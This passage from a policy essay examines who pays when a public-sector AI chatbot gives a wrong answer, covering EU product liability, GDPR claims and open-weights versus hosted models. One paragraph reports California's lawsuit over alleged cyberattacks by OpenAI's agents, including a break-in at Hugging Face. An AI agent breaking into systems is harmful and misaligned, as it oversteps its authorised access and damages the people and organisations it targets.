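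The woman with the missed deadline would have gained less from it than its supporters sometimes suggest. She would still have had to prove fault. The right to demand evidence applied only to high-risk systems, which most information chatbots are not. For other systems, the presumption applied only if a court found that proof was excessively difficult.

The European Parliament is divided over whether to try again. In a debate in October 2026, Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules, while the centre-right argued that the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI companies to the makers of phone chargers, who have to pay if their product explodes. The comparison works for the injured man, whom the new product rules already help, but those rules would create no liability for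 a charger that only made someone miss a deadline. The Italian Socialist Brando Benifei talked to Jahangir (2026) about how hard it is to divide responsibility among the companies that contribute to an AI system, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and that it made misleading statements about safety. The suit follows alleged cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents, including the break-in at Hugging Face, as Blycha and colleagues report. The case was brought by a government and concerns dangerous conduct, so it won't decide whether a resident can claim for a wrong answer, but it could establish what precautions a court expects from a developer.

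### Claims under data protection law

Data protection law is the only EU regime that could get the woman her €2,400 without a claim under national liability law. Article 82 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to compensation when a breach of the regulation causes them material or non-material damage, including purely financial loss. The regulation also requires personal data to be accurate.

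This doesn't help if the chatbot gave everyone the same wrong deadline, because a general rule isn't information about her. But if she had logged in and the chatbot had used her child's date of birth to work out that "your deadline is 31 October", that statement would relate to her and arguably be inaccurate personal data. The city, as the controller, would then have to pay unless it proved that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage.

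The Court of Justice held in *Österreichische Post* (2023) that people can claim compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR only if a breach caused them actual damage, but that the damage doesn't have to be serious. Public bodies aren't exempt, and later that year the court decided a case against Bulgaria's tax agency after hackers had published people's data. No court seems to have applied Article 82 to a deadline that a chatbot calculated wrongly, and a city could argue that its data was right and only its legal conclusion was wrong.

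Claiming against the developer is harder. A developer that just processes data on the city's behalf is liable only if it broke the rules for processors or went against the city's instructions. A developer whose model miscalculates a date has probably done neither.

Data protection law also helps with proof, because people can ask the city for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. This may include their stored conversation, which the woman should ask for early, before the city deletes it.

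The table compares the main routes for the two people.

| Route | Lost benefit of €2,400 | Injury from unsafe water |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the decision | Good chances in German social law; poor in Britain; in the United States only where a statute allows it | No use |
| Damages from the state | Possible in Germany with proof of negligence; doubtful in England; almost impossible against the US government | Possible in Germany; better chances in England; uncertain against the US government |
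| EU product liability, against the city | Excluded | Possible if the fault is in the software and the service counts as commercial |
| EU product liability, against the developer | Excluded | Possible if the model was defective and the city's design wasn't to blame |
| GDPR | Possible if the answer contained inaccurate data about her | Only if the answer contained inaccurate data about him |

### Should liability follow control?

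It seems fair that whoever controls the faulty layer should pay. *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), by the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, puts this idea in economic terms. It argues that the law should place the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to do so. If cities had to pay for every guess a model makes, developers would have less reason to train their models to abstain.

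But many errors involve more than one layer. When a failed search leads a model to guess, the city and the developer could each have prevented the wrong answer. The cheapest way to avoid such errors may also change as models improve or a city's documents get older.

A citizen would also struggle to find the fault. Even New York's auditors didn't establish why the city's chatbot failed, and the woman has at best a screenshot. An expert's report on a language model could easily cost more than €2,400, so a rule requiring her to identify the faulty layer first would in practice leave her without a remedy.

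One answer is that the public body should pay first and then recover the money from its supplier. The injured person then has a single, solvent defendant that can't disappear. The public body also chose the supplier, keeps the records and can negotiate about them before anything goes wrong.

EU law already works much like this for injuries. Under the product liability directive, the man can claim everything from the city, which can then pursue the developer under national law. Section 15 of the German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), divides the final cost mainly according to how far each party caused the damage. Suppose the man's lost wages, treatment and pain add up to €9,000, and a court attributes two thirds of the damage to the model. The city would pay him €9,000 and recover €6,000 from the developer. The GDPR has a similar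 rule for controllers and processors that are responsible for the same damage.

The proposal is weakest on how the city recovers the money from the developer. The directive protects the injured person from contractual limits but leaves claims between the companies and the city largely to national law, so a cap in the developer's terms may reduce what the city gets back. The directive specifically allows small software firms to agree with their customers that the firms won't have to reimburse them, but doesn't settle whether a very large developer can do the same. The city also has to prove how much of the harm the model caused. It knows more than the man does, but it can't examine the model's closed weights either.

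German state liability partly works the opposite way, since an authority that was merely negligent can refer a victim to someone else who is liable. That rule made some sense when the victim could claim on another driver's insurance instead, but it makes less sense when the victim would have to bring a lawsuit about a foreign company's model. In the United States, Congress would have to waive part of the government's immunity before anyone could make a federal agency pay first.

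The proposal is most convincing for lost benefits, because the city would pay only what the woman would have received with the right date. It can afford that without a supplier's help. But because the city would have owed that money anyway, it would have little loss to recover. The developer would therefore pay nothing for its part in the mistake, and only the risk of losing customers would encourage it to improve the model.

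A duty to pay could also make cities too cautious, to the detriment of residents. They might set their chatbots to refuse every question about deadlines, or shut the chatbots down. They might also face false claims, since anyone who missed a deadline could blame the chatbot. A city can deal with these by keeping dated records of the chatbot's answers and giving each user a copy. If it doesn't, it seems fairer to resolve any doubt about what the chatbot said in favor of a resident who had no way of keeping the record herself.

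## Would open weights or a domestic model make responsibility clearer?

A city that pays compensation for a wrong answer may have to argue with a foreign developer about who caused the error, without being able to examine the developer's model. The city could avoid part of that argument by depending less on the developer. It could run foreign open weights on public servers, buy from a domestic company, or use a model trained by a public institution.

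| | Foreign open weights on public servers | Model hosted by a domestic company | Publicly built model on public servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed version | Yes, as long as the public body keeps its copy | Only if the contract promises one | Yes |
| Inspection | Weights, but seldom the training data | Whatever the contract or a domestic court can obtain | Weights, data and training records |
| Remote withdrawal | Technically impossible | Possible, but subject to domestic law | Technically impossible |
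| Security and monitoring | Public body | Company for the model, public body for the service | Public body |
| Safety testing | Public body | Company for the model, public body for the service | Builder for the model, public body for the service |
| Incident response | Public body alone | Shared | Public body, with whatever help the builder offers |

Buying from a domestic company changes the government's legal position more than the technology. The company can still replace a model or close an account, but the country's own courts can order it to explain why. France and Germany announced a partnership of this kind with the French developer Mistral and the German software company SAP in November 2025. According to Lu and colleagues, the system for public administration will run in European data centres, and a board of European nationals will oversee it. A domestic supplier may have built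 its model on foreign weights, so a public body should ask where the weights came from.

A publicly built model can come with fewer promises than a commercial one. In May 2026, Singapore's state-funded SEA-LION project released a model based on Alibaba's Qwen3.6. Its description, AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, warns that the team has not aligned the model for safety or tested it against hostile prompts. It tells users to do their own safety training and disclaims all liability. A ministry could negotiate more support, but if it just downloads the model, it has to do the safety work itself.

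### A public service on ten graphics cards

Portugal's gov.pt chatbot, which opened in January 2025, uses a model from a large technology company and covers more than 2,300 public services. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (Branco, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative built at the University of Lisbon that runs on local machines. The team worked with the agency responsible for gov.pt and gave their chatbot about 2,300 pages from the same website.

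Gervásio 70B, the developers' best model, is Meta's Llama 3.3 with further training in Portuguese. Storing each weight in 4 bits lets it run with about 48 gigabytes of graphics memory. For each question, the software first finds up to ten relevant page titles and uses the model to check whether the question fits any of them. If it does, the model receives up to three full documents and generates an answer. Otherwise, the user gets a message that the question is outside the model's field.

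The researchers wrote 146 short questions and made a longer, chattier version of each. The website had answers to 250 of these 292 questions. Another model scored each reply from 0 to 5 for its similarity to a reference answer. A separate test used 61 questions that a government chatbot should decline, such as requests for a dirty joke or a diagnosis of depression.

| System | Short questions | Longer questions | Improper questions declined |
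|---|---|---|---|
| gov.pt chatbot | 4.02 | 4.01 | 100% |
| Gervásio 70B with document search | 4.14 | 3.97 | 98% |
| Gervásio 70B alone | 3.53 | 3.55 | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B alone | 3.29 | 3.45 | 92% |
| Gervásio 8B with document search | 2.84 | 2.70 | 97% |

The local system did about as well as the commercial one, and the small differences between them could be chance. Document search helped the large model a lot, but the 8-billion-parameter model still did poorly with it. Without search, Gervásio 70B declined fewer improper questions than the Llama model it came from. The gap was about three questions, which is only weak evidence that the Portuguese training made the model less cautious. With search, the check against page titles probably caused most of the refusals, so the 98% figure is little evidence of how the model would handle a harmful question that resembled a public service.

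The scoring may also have favoured the local system. Llama 3.3 70B, the model from which Gervásio 70B was made, scored the answers and may give higher scores to wording like its own. The scoring measured similarity to a reference answer, so an answer with one wrong deadline could still score well. Gervásio 70B also rejected about 15 of the 250 questions it should have answered (6%) because it misclassified them as off topic.

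Branco and colleagues call the service affordable but give no price in euros. They also leave out the pay of the people who would monitor the service, repair it at night and test each new version. They ran their load tests on a machine with ten NVIDIA L40 graphics cards. When 100 people used the large model at once, a reply of 100 tokens (a short paragraph) typically took 23 seconds. With 500 people, it typically took a minute, and one reply in 20 took at least 89 seconds. GOV.UK Chat takes 10.7 seconds on average for a whole answer. More machines would shorten the wait. The small model was much faster, but its answers were worse.

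The experiment is good evidence that a public body can run an information chatbot without a hosted model. But a foreign developer, Meta, still trained the base model.

### What a supplier can no longer do

Grogan argues that open weights give a government the most control, even though anyone can have them. A government that holds the weights can run them on an isolated network and retrain them on secret data. It has no usage policy to negotiate, and the model keeps working if the developer goes bankrupt. Grogan's example is gpt-oss, a pair of models that OpenAI released in August 2025 under the permissive Apache licence. An agency can run them without a relationship with OpenAI, so a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon couldn't arise.

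A public body running its own copy of an open-weights model can keep using it after the developer withdraws it. The American order that switched off Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 could not have stopped a copy already running in Lisbon. Open weights also make it easier to investigate a bad answer. Months later, the public body can run the stored question and documents through exactly the same weights, then change one part at a time. If the answers change overnight, the public body can rule out the possibility that a developer replaced the model or tightened a filter without its knowledge.

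Responsibility becomes clearer mainly because more of it falls on one party. An injured person may have one fewer party to sue, because the EU's new product liability directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A developer that releases free weights to attract customers to its cloud might not qualify for this exemption, but a university probably would.

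A public body that holds a model's weights still inherits the effects of the developer's training, including any censorship. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reported in October 2026 that Qwen doesn't acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong. A public body can retrain such a model, but it first has to find out what needs changing, and it can't do that by reading the weights.

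A licence can also limit what a government does with weights it already has. The developer can't switch off a downloaded copy, but it can sue someone who breaks the licence. When Singapore began SEA-LION, the licence for Meta's first Llama model ruled out commercial use. The team wanted companies to be able to use its work, so it trained its first models from scratch. Later open models had more permissive licences, which let the team build on them instead.

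A downloaded model also keeps its faults until whoever runs it fixes them. When a developer finds a new jailbreak, it can change the filters on its hosted service for all customers at once. Someone who runs a downloaded model has to learn of the problem, then find or make a repair and test it. The developer may never release a better version. An AFP report carried by SpaceDaily in December 2025 said that Meta, which had led American work on open models, was concentrating on closed ones. Gervásio 70B would keep running if Meta never released another open model, but its team would eventually have to move to another company's base model to keep up.

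The best open models are some months behind the best closed ones. An entrepreneur quoted in Arab News' *As US battles China on AI, some companies choose Chinese* said people who need cutting-edge capabilities go back to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, "but most applications don't need that". The Lisbon results support this view for questions that a government website already answers. They don't cover harder work, such as applying benefit law to a disputed claim, where a weaker model could make more mistakes.

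Choosing the strongest open model often means choosing a Chinese one. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, counts more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face. Using a Chinese model can make a service politically vulnerable even if the supplier can't interfere with it. In September 2026, the website of the US Federal Register, which lists proposed regulations, was offering a Qwen-powered search of public comments. The search disappeared on 16 September, around the time people began posting about it, according to AsiaOne's *US government website used AI search tool from China* (2026). The week before, the FBI had accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the allegation unfounded.

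Senator Mark Warner said the risk depended on whether Alibaba's systems had processed American data. Users couldn't check this, and the National Archives, which runs the website, didn't answer questions. The comments were public, so the security risk may have been small. But a government that runs its own model can disclose as little about it as any company.

### Buy or build, for one chatbot

Lu and colleagues suggest that governments judge their options by seven criteria. Several of them led development of SEA-LION or Switzerland's Apertus, so they know the work well and have some stake in it. The table applies their criteria to gov.pt, where the options are to keep the hosted model, run an adapted open model or train a new one.

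| Criterion | The gov.pt chatbot | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | A foreign cut-off would stop the chatbot but not the website | Adapted open model, slightly |
| Privacy, safety and security | The pages are public, but people may type in personal details; the state would have to guard its own servers | Adapted open model, if the agency has a security team |
| Cost | Nobody has published the price of either system or the number of users | Unclear |
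| Economic development | A Portuguese university already maintains the model | Adapted open model |
| Resources and sustainability | Ten graphics cards are within reach; training from scratch takes thousands | Hosted or adapted open model |
| National fit | Training in Portuguese raised scores without search by 0.10 to 0.24 points | Adapted open model |
| Changing costs and capabilities | New models appear every few months | Whichever is easiest to replace |

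The fifth row rules out a new model. Apertus, which has 70 billion parameters, took about 6 million chip-hours to train. Singapore adapted a Llama model of the same size with about 76,000, or 1.3% as many. With the experiments that come before the final training run, a new model can take 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as that run alone. Switzerland had special reasons to train Apertus anyway. It had just opened a public supercomputer with 11,000 suitable chips, and it wanted to show that developers could make a good model while respecting data owners' rights. Lu and colleagues advise governments with less money or expertise to adapt an open model.

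Most of the other rows favour the Lisbon approach, but the criteria have no fixed weights. If the Portuguese agency has nobody to watch its servers at weekends, the second row could outweigh all the others, and the agency should keep the hosted model. Cost could also reverse the result. A hosted model is billed by use, so it tends to be cheaper for a little-used service, while a public body pays for its own machines even when they are idle.

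The framework also includes triggers for reviewing the decision, such as a supplier's price rise, a new law or a big improvement in open models. For gov.pt, Meta's move towards closed models would be a reason to reconsider the choice of base model.

One of the framework's examples is misleading. Lu and colleagues cite New York's failed chatbot, which they describe as internally developed, to warn that building carries risks too. But Microsoft supplied the chatbot's AI, and the chatbot searched the city's own pages, which is close to the combination of a proprietary model and controlled document search that they recommend as safer.

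### Who has switched, and why

Singapore has changed base models most often. In November 2025, SEA-LION moved from Meta's models to Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which the partners trained further on 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text. TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reports that the resulting model ranked first among open models under 200 billion parameters on SEA-HELM. The SEA-LION project created that test suite itself, and a high rank on it doesn't show how well a public service would work. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore said the aim was AI that is "open, affordable, and locally relevant", according to TechNode Global.

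The project had other practical reasons for its choices. Earlier base models had been trained on too little Khmer, Burmese and Lao, and users in the region preferred smaller models because they cost less to run. The project also hasn't committed to one supplier. GovInsider's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* lists versions built on American and Chinese models and one built on the Swiss model Apertus. Singapore's government has put S$70 million into the programme that includes SEA-LION and a second family of models, but doesn't expect it to match the world's best. Tan (2025), in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*, describes SEA-LION as a model grounded in regional context that isn't competing on global leaderboards.

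Japan is comparing domestic and foreign models before deciding which to use. Its government AI platform, GENAI, opened to about 100,000 officials in May 2026, and the Digital Agency plans to extend it to 180,000. From September to November, the agency planned to test models from NTT Data, Fujitsu and Preferred Networks on a Japanese cloud service. Officials see answers without knowing which model produced them and pick the one they prefer. The models already on the platform include Amazon's Nova Lite and several from Anthropic, according to eWeek's *Japan Tests Domestic LLMs Against Claude and Amazon Nova*.

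The Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models* gives two main reasons for the trial. The agency wants models that suit Japanese vocabulary and cultural values, and it wants government orders to create steady demand for domestic AI. No results seem to have appeared yet. When they do, they will show which answers officials prefer, but officials can prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy correct one.

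The trial may also help with responsibility. *Japan government AI trial puts vendor know-how safeguards in focus* (Sekiguchi, 2026) reports that a model's development history and the legality of its training data are becoming part of procurement. A buyer that gets these records before signing can examine them when a model fails.

In July 2026, South Korea promised to launch a free chatbot built on domestic technology that year, to reduce reliance on foreign platforms. Nearly 23 million of its 51 million people had used ChatGPT that February, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *South Korea Promises Free Homegrown AI Chatbot This Year* (2026).

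These governments cite language, cost, local industry and independence as their reasons. None mentions making it easier for a citizen to find out who caused a wrong answer.

### The case for managed dependence

A government that runs its own model still depends on others. The Lisbon team used American chips and an American base model. American companies design most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them (Singh and Sengupta, 2025). *Sovereign AI*, the paper that describes this supply chain, argues that governments should choose which dependencies to accept and manage those well, instead of trying to remove them all. Both authors work for the consulting firm Accenture, though they wrote the paper in a personal capacity.

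They express part of the choice as a formula. Openness, O, runs from 0 for isolation to 1 for full participation in international AI, and a government picks the value that maximises

(1 − α) × g × ln(1 + kO) − λ × p × O.

The first part is the benefit, which grows more slowly as openness increases. Its size depends on g and k, and α is the weight the government gives to sovereignty. The second part is the risk of exposure, where p is the cost of each extra unit of openness and λ is how much the government minds it. Setting the slope to zero gives the best value:

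O = (1 − α)g ÷ (λp) − 1 ÷ k.

With invented values of α = 0.5, g = 1, k = 4, λ = 1 and p = 0.6, the best openness is 0.58. If the government concluded after a sudden cut-off that exposure was twice as harmful as it had thought, the best openness would fall to 0.17. Isolation would be best only if p reached 2.

Nobody has measured these quantities, and the shape of the two curves already makes a middle answer likely. In the formula, risk also grows steadily, whereas a foreign order can stop a whole service in an afternoon. Still, the formula explains why a government might reasonably respond to the Fable episode by reducing its dependence without ending it.

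A large developer can watch for attacks across thousands of customers, while a small town may have two people running all its computers. Singh and Sengupta warn that a government can gradually lose control after launch, as updates and connections to outside services bring back foreign dependencies. They think India, for example, has invested in data and computing without a coordinated way to govern how its models change. A public body that can't keep testing its own model may be safer with a supplier that keeps testing its model, provided the contract gives the public body notice and records.

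Managed dependence could mean using a hosted model for ordinary questions, keeping sensitive files on public servers and having an open model ready as a fallback. Lu and colleagues also advise governments to use a range of suppliers for software, chips and energy. Japan already does some of this. The Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI* page lists a collaboration with OpenAI in October 2025 and a call for domestic models two months later. The US General Services Administration says it built USAi, a government-run platform, partly because commercial AI tools had raised concerns about data and control.

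Small towns could share the expense of running an open model by having a national agency run it for all of them. Each town would then have a supplier again, and would need to agree with the agency on who tests updates, who keeps the logs and who pays when an answer is wrong. Unlike a foreign supplier, the agency would be a public body under the same courts as the town.
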